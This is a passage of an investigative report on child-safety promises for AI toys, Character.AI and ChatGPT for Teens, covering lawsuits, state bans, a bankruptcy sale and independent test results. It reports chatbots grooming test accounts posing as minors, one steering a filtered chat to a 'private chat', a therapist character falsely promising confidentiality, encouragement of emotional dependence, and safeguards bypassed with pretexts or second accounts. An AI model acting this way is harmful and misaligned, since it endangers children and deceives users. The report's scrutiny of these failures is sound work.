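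OpenAI's broader commitment to keep minors safe looks weaker. OpenAI acted on Kumma only after PIRG published its findings, which suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the problem. In March 2026, PIRG identified more than 20 children's toys that reportedly ran on ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also posed as a toymaker called "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and applied to several AI companies for access. Most required only an email address, a credit card and a ticked box, and only Anthropic asked about use by minors. With checks like these, a suspended toymaker could probably return under another name.

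No outsider has verified how consistently OpenAI applies its policy to toys, or how long FoloToy's suspension lasted. OpenAI can enforce the policy against a toymaker, but parents have no obvious way to hold OpenAI to it.

### Amazon starts screening toys

Within days of PIRG's 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys it had criticised, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They also asked the two companies to warn families who had already bought one and offer refunds. Amazon at first replied that it required third-party sellers to obey the law, which they already had to do.

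Amazon changed its position on 2 December. Brands that sell AI toys on its site must now get approval in advance and "meet additional safety and privacy requirements", according to a company statement quoted in TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Fairplay says Amazon removed toys from eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Ropet, Curio and Miko. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Amazon also removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified. One was a plush cat that NBC's testers had easily gotten to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

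Amazon has removed most of the toys it said it would, which anyone can verify by searching the site. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Fairplay searched and found a few still listed. The new requirements are much harder to assess. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said it was unclear how Amazon would approve brands in future and urged it to make the process transparent. Requiring a privacy policy would do little about the panda's answers, but an hour-long conversation with each toy, repeated whenever the model changed, might have caught them.

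Sellers may also get around the screening. Fairplay reported that AI companions marketed to adults were still on sale. Before the removals, the coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many of which were promoted for children as young as three but had an age setting of 16 to 18. If Amazon relies on the age that a seller enters, sellers can avoid the rule by entering a higher one, as easily as others relabelled water beads as vase fillers.

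The removals also seem indiscriminate. Miko 3 had improved since 2025, and its maker says that PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safeguards, yet the company's toys were removed along with the panda. This may be reasonable as a temporary measure just before Christmas, when mistakes would reach many children. But if toys that improve are treated the same as toys that don't, toymakers have less reason to fix theirs. With published criteria, Miko would know what it has to do to return.

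Walmart made a similar but vaguer statement, telling Giella that it has controls to block children's AI toys that don't meet its "certification requirements", which it didn't explain. It is too early to say whether Amazon's or Walmart's measures will last. Either retailer can enforce its rules by removing a seller's products, but neither shoppers nor regulators can make it keep a voluntary rule.

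### Why companies can act faster than regulators

OpenAI cut off FoloToy one day after PIRG's 2025 report. A month after the report, US senators had only written a letter expressing their concern (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). The first statewide ban on sales takes effect more than a year after the report.

A supplier or shop can act this quickly because it is deciding whom to do business with. It can rely on its contract, without waiting for an injury or proving in court that a toy is dangerous. A regulator usually needs a law that covers the danger, and the federal tests that toys must pass cover hazards like lead, small parts and batteries, not what a toy says. Writing such a law takes time, partly because lawmakers have to consult the people it will affect and define which products it covers.

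A supplier or shop can control only its own business. FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website, so Amazon's screening would not have kept the bear off the market. eBay received the same letter as Amazon but had not followed Amazon's example by early December. Removing a listing does nothing about toys already sold, unless the retailer contacts the buyers. A supplier could do more about those toys, because a toy that depends on an online model stops answering if the supplier cuts off access and the toymaker has no replacement.

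### California and New York pause sales

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law that bans companies from making or selling certain toys for under-16s that contain AI companion chatbots. The ban lasts four years from 1 January 2027. Some earlier descriptions give the age limit as 18, because a previous version of the bill used that age, but *When a toy becomes a friend* (Giella and Belsky, 2026) gives it as 16 in the law as signed.

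New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling such toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. It covers stuffed animals, dolls and robots that use the internet to hold conversations with children, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). A toy for 14-year-olds could therefore be legal in New York but not in California.

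Compliance with either ban is much easier to check than a promise to strengthen safeguards, because an inspector only has to establish what the toy is and whom it is for, not how it behaves after an hour of use. The bans also apply to toymakers that no retailer screens, though they may still be hard to enforce against foreign companies that post toys directly to customers.

Toymakers argue that good products exist and that standards would be better than bans. Miko told Giella that it supports clear standards and is working to comply with the state laws. The company describes its robot as educational and says the robot outperforms leading general-purpose models in its own child-safety tests, but the results are weak evidence until someone else repeats the tests. Murray and colleagues, who are critical of the toys, give the educational argument some support. They cite a study in which a chatbot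 improved results in primary school English classes for speakers of other languages, but note that researchers want specialised systems for this rather than the general-purpose models in today's toys.

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, makes a broader case against California's ban in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). He argues that researchers know very little about how AI toys affect children and will know little more in 2031 if nobody can buy the toys. He also thinks scrutiny works better than prohibition, and points to FoloToy's response to PIRG's report.

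Kumma is a fair example, but Alilo faced scrutiny too, and its bunny failed again a year later. This scrutiny also depends on a consumer group having time to test a handful of toys each year, while dozens more are on sale. Hinduja's argument about research is stronger. Researchers can still study a toy in a laboratory if shops are banned from selling it, but they can't easily observe what happens when a child lives with one for a year. But letting companies sell the toys widely is a risky way to learn whether they harm children's development, particularly as nobody has to collect the results.

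The coalition that wrote to Amazon asked for a pause until independent tests showed the toys were safe. California's pause ends after four years, whether or not tests have shown that. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced the bill, says the pause will give the state time to get protections right. If the state hasn't written any standards by 2031, toys as poorly tested as the first Kumma could be sold there again.

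## Character.AI: safety promises from the first lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers, made several safety promises after a boy's death, then went bankrupt and looked for a buyer. FoloToy still owned the Kumma bear when PIRG retested it, but whether Character.AI's promises last may soon depend on a new owner that didn't make them.

Character.AI is a chatbot service that people use mainly for companionship and role-play. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021. Users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Some characters imitate celebrities or cartoon heroes, and others present themselves as therapists or doctors. The company therefore has to control thousands of characters that it did not write, which is harder than controlling a single character.

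### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), she alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

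Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true, and the parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

### A separate model for teenagers

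On 22 October 2024, as the lawsuit became public, Character.AI announced changes to its models to make users under 18 less likely to encounter sexual or otherwise sensitive content. It also promised better detection of conversations that broke its rules, a clearer reminder in every chat that the character was not a real person, and a notice after an hour's use. It had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases about self-harm.

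Anyone with an account could check whether the reminder and the notice appeared. The promise that teenagers would be "less likely" to see such content is much harder to check, because the company gave no figure for how often they had seen it before. The hourly notice doesn't seem to have deterred many people from long sessions. Users averaged 120 minutes a day in autumn 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), though they might have stayed longer without the notice.

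Three weeks after the announcement, Futurism reported that a character openly presented as an abuser had groomed a test account whose user claimed to be 15. Jones quotes an entry in MIT's AI Risk Repository that describes "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior toward users posing as minors."

On 12 December 2024, days after two Texas families filed another lawsuit, Character.AI announced a separate model for under-18s with stricter limits on romantic content. New filters would check both what teenagers typed and what the characters answered. Only teenagers who had given their real age would get the under-18 model by default.

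The company also promised parental controls for the first quarter of 2025, and it met that deadline by launching Parental Insights on 25 March. The feature sent parents a weekly email showing how long their child spent on the service each day and with which characters, but not what they had said to each other. This protects teenagers' privacy, which is a reasonable aim, but a parent could learn that a child had spent ten hours with one character without learning that they had talked about suicide. The teenager also had to enter the parent's email address, and a child with something to hide is probably the least likely to do so.

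### What testers found on children's accounts

Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published the results of a test of Character.AI's version for teenagers in September 2025. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for 50 hours in total. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. The largest category, with 296, was grooming or sexual exploitation, and the rest included emotional manipulation and encouragement of violence.

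Character.AI replied that the groups had not consulted it before publishing, so it could not comment on how they had designed the tests. It added that it had invested heavily in safety.

The groups wanted tighter rules for such services, and they chose which interactions to count as harmful. Their researchers were also looking for harmful interactions, so an ordinary teenager would probably encounter them less often. But the accounts gave a child's age, so the researchers were testing the protections the company had announced nine months earlier. Nearly 300 sexual or grooming interactions in 50 hours are too many to be rare failures. Nobody had run the same test before the separate model launched, so it may still have been an improvement.

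Another test suggests one reason the filters did not protect children better. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an exchange, quoted in a bankruptcy filing, between a researcher posing as a 12-year-old and a character that gave its age as 21. The conversation turned sexual, and when the filter blocked one of the character's messages, the character suggested continuing in a private chat, although they were already in one. The company could have counted the blocked message as a success, but the grooming continued.

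### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and gradually lower that limit. It would estimate users' ages with its own software and outside age-checking services. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories with characters. The company promised more than California's new companion chatbot law required, since the law did not mandate a ban. Giella reports that the company called the changes "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

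This was the company's clearest promise. It had a date, and an outsider could check part of it in minutes by opening an account with a 15-year-old's date of birth and trying to start a chat. It also meant the company no longer had to make every conversation safe for a teenager, which it had failed to do in a year of trying.

Character.AI removed open-ended chat for users it knew to be under 18. How well this works depends on how many other minors the company can identify, and most public evidence on that comes from officials. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026, less than two months after the ban took effect. The complaint alleges that the company failed to implement age gates, obtain parental consent or verify identities, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Because it was filed so soon, the complaint is presumably based mainly on what the company did before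 the ban, which makes it weak evidence about the new age checks.

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia criticised the restrictions again in October 2026. The officials considered the restrictions incomplete and feared that a future buyer could circumvent or reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their view deserves some weight because several of these states had been investigating the company since the Setzer lawsuit, but the Illinois summary does not include how many minors still got in.

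Researchers could measure this by opening accounts with false adult birth dates, writing as 14-year-olds do, and recording how long the company takes to request proof of age. The share of accounts that never receive a request would be more useful than a count of the minors the company removed, because that count leaves out those it missed.

The company announced further measures in 2026, including closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who express suicidal thoughts. It evidently built some way of spotting users at risk, because *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the data the company later put up for sale included internal risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer could therefore acquire a list of the vulnerable people the system was meant to protect.

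### Settlements without public safety terms

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and other families. Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports five lawsuits. Character.AI paid an undisclosed amount, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Florida court did not close Garcia's case until that October.

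The parties did not publish the terms when they announced the settlements, so outsiders could not tell whether Character.AI had accepted any safety duties. If it had, probably only the families who signed could enforce them. Evenflo's customers were in a stronger position, because a judge has to approve a class action settlement and anyone could read what Evenflo had promised.

A private settlement can still be the right choice for a grieving family, since it brings compensation sooner and spares them a trial. But the public loses the evidence a trial might have produced. A trial of Garcia's claims might have shown what Character.AI knew about its characters, as New Mexico's case did for Meta.

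### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims against it, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The app, brand, AI models and user accounts needed another buyer.

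Two days after the filing, the 40 attorneys general set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the template contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

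In its 16 November contract with the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, Character.AI made statements about users' consent, age checks and minors that would lapse when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Smirks and Pangs accepted no safety or privacy rules for the period after closing. The sale also depended on a court order that freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations and imposed no duties that the buyer had not agreed to.

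On 20 November, 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the sale. It concerned the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data and could resell the data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. The states also argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data, and that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state laws require. They asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations from the sale.

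The chatbots themselves had given some users an even stronger assurance. When PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America tested a character posing as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company could not have kept that promise, because it stored the conversations and used them to train its models.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. It denied that it was selling to a data buyer, saying the new owner would run the service and users would keep their accounts and chats. It also said the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

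That meets much of what the states had asked for on children's chats, but its effect depends on how the company decides who is under 18. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2.1 million figure counts accounts whose users had declared that they were minors. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20, perhaps to get around the ban on open-ended chat, may be listed as an adult in the company's records. Unless the age checks have identified such users, their conversations will go to the new owner with everyone else's.

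The company's assurance also doesn't cover the AI models, which are part of the sale. Jones argues that excluding children's chats from the sale does not remove what the models learned from them. He cites FTC orders that made companies destroy algorithms as well as the data used to build them, including a 2022 order against WW International and its children's weight-loss app, Kurbo. The states have asked the court to keep models trained on certain sensitive data out of the sale. Deleting a model would protect users more thoroughly, but it could leave the buyer without a working product, so the judge may be reluctant to order it.

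As of 6 December, the court had not yet approved the sale and would decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

### What the buyer takes over

In an asset sale, the buyer gets the assets and contracts listed in the agreement, and a safety promise on a company's blog is normally neither. Smirks and Pangs would get the software that keeps known minors out of open-ended chat, but the promise would not oblige it to keep using that software. The ban was still in place when the states wrote to the court in October, more than ten months after it took effect. Character.AI had been under investigation throughout that time, which gave it a strong reason to keep its promise.

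The December announcement describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. It doesn't mention the ban or say how long the commitment lasts. The new owner could let 16-year-olds back in with a better filter and still claim to be maintaining high standards. It may well be tempted to, because the service has never made a profit and teenagers were among its keenest users.

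American bankruptcy law protects privacy promises more than safety promises. If a company's privacy policy forbids selling personal data, a judge can approve a sale that violates the policy only after an independent ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing held. Congress added this rule in 2005, a few years after Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. Lucy Thomson, who was appointed ombudsman in Character.AI's case on 18 November, must report to the court before any user data is sold. Her review also covers the platform's operations, so she could bring up the ban on under-18 chat, but no similar rule requires anyone to examine a bankrupt company's safety promises.

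The judge could make the ban enforceable by writing it into the order that approves the sale, with a fixed duration. Smirks and Pangs might then pay less or withdraw, which would hurt the company's creditors, although there is a backup bidder. Without such a term, the states would have to rely on their general laws, which apply to any owner. Under those laws, they can sue a new owner that repeats Character.AI's old safety claims when those claims are no longer true.

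Suing over the old owner's conduct is less promising. Kentucky is seeking civil penalties as well as a court order, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, but it may collect very little even if it wins. The two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts, and the buyer's contract is meant to protect the buyer from earlier claims.

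## ChatGPT and teenagers: from the Raine lawsuit to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has introduced the main protections for teenagers that it promised after the Raine lawsuit in 2025, and it delivered the first of them slightly ahead of its own deadline. Independent testers have since found that several of these protections don't work as a parent would expect.

### What OpenAI promised after the lawsuit

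Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and discussed suicide methods with him. They seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors. The case continues, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

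OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day. In it, the company promised parental controls "soon" and said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised the controls within a month and listed what they would do. According to that post, work on tools for families had begun earlier in the year, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the controls more than the decision to build them.

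| Measure | Promised timing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, with alerts about self-harm | On 2 September 2025, "within the next month" | 29 September 2025 |
| Age prediction | On 16 September 2025, no date | Rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Announced at launch | Gradual rollout from 18 August 2026 |
| Alerts about eating disorders | On 18 August 2026, "in the coming weeks" | 10 September 2026 |

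OpenAI delivered nearly everything on its September list. It had said parents could disable "memory and chat history", but OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) lists a switch only for memory, which may have been meant to cover both. OpenAI had also been "exploring" an emergency contact for teenagers, but the feature it now offers, Trusted Contact, is only for adults. It had not promised one for teenagers, though a worried parent could easily have taken "exploring" as a promise.

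### How the protections work

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and either can end the link at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager ends it. The parent can set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice conversations and image generation, but can't read the teenager's conversations.

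Parents rely on OpenAI to alert them. When its software detects signs that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be at risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and decide whether to contact the parent by email, text message or push notification. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that some alerts would be false alarms, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. By August 2026 it was also notifying parents when it banned a teenager's account over violence, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

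Other protections apply by default, without a parent's involvement. ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play for users known to be teenagers. A linked parent can switch this setting off, but the teenager can't.

Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers who have given a false age, a problem that also undermines Instagram's defaults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a separate AI model uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave to estimate whether they are under 18. If so, OpenAI applies the teenage limits. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can remove the limits by taking a selfie for an identity-checking company.

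ChatGPT for Teens combines these protections in a mode within ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also announced reminders to work through homework step by step, and Study Hours, when ChatGPT's tutoring mode is on by default. It promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers would be reminded to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

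### Tests of the earlier protections

Before OpenAI introduced parental controls, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. ChatGPT usually warned them about the risks but often gave detailed and dangerous answers once they said the request was for a school project, according to Fortune (2025).

The Family Online Safety Institute tested the new controls in November 2025 using a simulated teenager's account. It found that some settings took effect late and that risky content still got through, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes the institute's conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content." That autumn, Common Sense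 Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers overall and "Unacceptable Risk" as a source of mental health support.

Consumer Reports noted that a teenager could get around the controls simply by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in. Age prediction might eventually identify the owner of a second account as a teenager, but it has little information about someone who isn't logged in.

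### The same test before and after the launch

These results come from methods too different to show whether ChatGPT improved. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, was better placed to find out because it had just finished testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the teen version. It then repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The first round lasted from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Each accounted for about half of the more than 4,000 prompts.

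The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, gives the results. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. This made it harder for the testers to adjust their standards after seeing ChatGPT's answers.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The results therefore show how the product changed for a teenager using it, but not whether the teen mode itself made ChatGPT better or worse. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

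### The alerts that did not arrive

Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, to find out what triggers an alert. They posed as four fictional teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements about the danger. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alert arrived for any of the accounts within that time or afterward.

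The testers received four alerts during their longer rounds of testing. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. It triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts and triggered two alerts, each within an hour. These later alerts did not show when the worrying conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more alerts as the conversations on those subjects continued.

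The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time may be poorly protected. But the accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in other ways too. For example, they were paid accounts, while the new ones were free. One of the later alerts also came on 28 August, only three days into the second round. That seems inconsistent with alerts needing weeks of history, unless the testers had already been using that account.

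OpenAI offered a different explanation, saying that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The institute checked and found that it had linked some of its accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

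This objection is partly right. An account linked for ten minutes tests only the waiting period, so the institute can't count every account that produced no alert as a failure of the alert system. The institute did not publish the most important figure, which is how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't apply to accounts that had been linked long enough and still produced no alert.

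The waiting period is also a problem for parents. In early August, OpenAI's help page told parents that alerts were on by default once they linked accounts, and it did not mention a delay. If a worried mother links her account to her son's at eight in the evening and he tells ChatGPT at nine that he wants to die, OpenAI's system may not yet be able to alert her, though she would reasonably expect it to. Parents who have just linked accounts are also more likely than most to need an alert, since worry is a common reason for setting up the controls.

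There may be good reasons for OpenAI to send few alerts. One of the invented teenagers had an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger, so a careful reviewer might have hesitated. Frequent alerts could also discourage teenagers from asking for help. But the other three characters gave no such reason to withhold an alert, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would rather risk a false alarm. Its 2026 announcement promised alerts only "in limited high-risk situations", which is a weaker commitment.

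OpenAI released the alerts on time in September 2025, and anyone could have checked the settings page to confirm they were on. Only a test using a realistic conversation, with someone waiting to receive the alert, showed that a parent might not get one.

### Missed crisis referrals

The institute also checked how ChatGPT answered the 201 prompts for which the psychiatrists wanted a crisis resource. It used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

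| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

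The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the 74% in the table, which excludes advice to talk to a trusted adult. Since 94% of the answers gave that advice, it must have appeared in at least 20 of the 26 percentage points counted as missed referrals. The advice is better than nothing, though it doesn't help much if the teenager has no adult to trust.

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six answers and may mean little. The share of answers naming a hotline changed more, and the change varied widely by topic. It fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and other substances.

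The institute expects at least 95% of answers that need a crisis resource to include one, a standard OpenAI never promised to meet. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms the institute tests for: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and delusional beliefs. Of the answers about suicide and self-harm, 88% gave some kind of resource. ChatGPT had also missed the threshold before the launch.

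OpenAI disputes the decline. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be true. Real teenagers ask different questions from the institute's testers, and the number of hotlines displayed could have risen just because more teenagers were using ChatGPT after school restarted. OpenAI's data would be more persuasive if the company published the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

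### What worked and what got worse

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It generally did not give out self-harm methods or plans for extreme dieting. The institute's clinicians judged much of its advice in the second round to be sound, and sometimes better than in the first. When testers posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked for help hiding it from her mother, ChatGPT declined and repeatedly told her to see a doctor. However, the parent would not be told about that conversation unless an alert went out.

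After the launch, ChatGPT's answers became about half as long, which should help a teenager in distress, but they were harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on the same prompts. ChatGPT also almost stopped asking questions that could show how much danger someone was in, such as whether they had taken anything. Nearly all of its answers to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

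ChatGPT's behaviour seems to have changed very little after the promise about emotional dependence. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," in both rounds of testing. It still spoke of having favourite things and enjoying the chats. It sometimes said it would not take part in a violent role-play, then continued the scene.

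Homework reminders were a clearer failure. OpenAI had said the reminders would redirect teenagers who wanted a shortcut towards step-by-step help. In 80 tests with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% of the time before the launch.

The break reminders also fell short of their description. In nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw only two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new chats may never see one.

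OpenAI has a better answer to the criticism of Study Hours. The testers found that a teenager could leave the tutoring mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI told Fried that this was deliberate, and its announcement had said only that the mode would be on by default. However, OpenAI describes quiet hours as times when ChatGPT can't be used, and testers could get around them by changing the time zone on their device.

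### Thirteen years old on an adult's account

Testers also registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, puberty and needing a lift from their parents. In some prompts, they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

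OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to make a prediction and deliberately uses several signals rather than accepting what a user says. The institute stopped its test after one week, so the accounts might still have moved later. Not relying on one statement also makes some sense, because it could be a joke or come from a younger brother using the same account.

Even so, OpenAI has done less than it promised. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) said that when the company was unsure of someone's age, it would "default to the under-18 experience". By January 2026 this had become "a safer experience". OpenAI now says that users receive some extra protection while it decides whether they are under 18, but less than in ChatGPT for Teens. Applying the full teenage limits to every new user would annoy many adults, which may explain the change. But OpenAI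 should surely be unsure of a user's age if they repeatedly say they are 13.

### Can an institute funded by OpenAI judge ChatGPT?

The Youth AI Safety Institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it tests, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute says it has complete editorial independence over its results. ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI on its 2025 parental controls, and one of the group's directors called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement.

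These ties are less worrying because the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but not decide the findings. A reader might instead suspect a bias against ChatGPT, since Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety and a harsh verdict attracts attention. Other testers can use the published prompts, dates and percentages to try to repeat the results, which helps address both concerns. But the institute did not measure how closely its own testers agreed when scoring the answers.

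The institute has verified the effect of OpenAI's promises more thoroughly than anyone else outside the company, though important gaps remain. On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts and how often alerts failed to arrive. OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts and could estimate how often alerts fail. The institute later noted that the company had published no safety data for individual features that would let outsiders check its claims. Without the number of linked families, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the alerts cover most teenagers or only a small minority, as with the less popular British internet filters.

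### What OpenAI has changed since October

By late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warned parents that after they link accounts, it "may take up to a few hours" before alerts can be sent. This corrects the omission, but parents still have to wait. The page also warns that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers.

At the end of November, OpenAI was gradually introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence to others. These may help some families, but they don't address the institute's findings about suicide and eating disorders. No independent tester appears to have published a retest of the alerts since October. Repeating the test with accounts linked for at least a day would settle much of the argument about the waiting period.

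OpenAI has kept its parental controls for more than a year and expanded them, but at least one default setting may have changed. In early August 2026, the help page listed the setting that lets OpenAI train its models on teenagers' conversations as off by default. By late October, the page listed it as on. OpenAI may have reversed a protective default, or it may have corrected an error, since a picture in its 2025 announcement also showed the setting on. Parents who relied on the August page would have needed to check the setting again.

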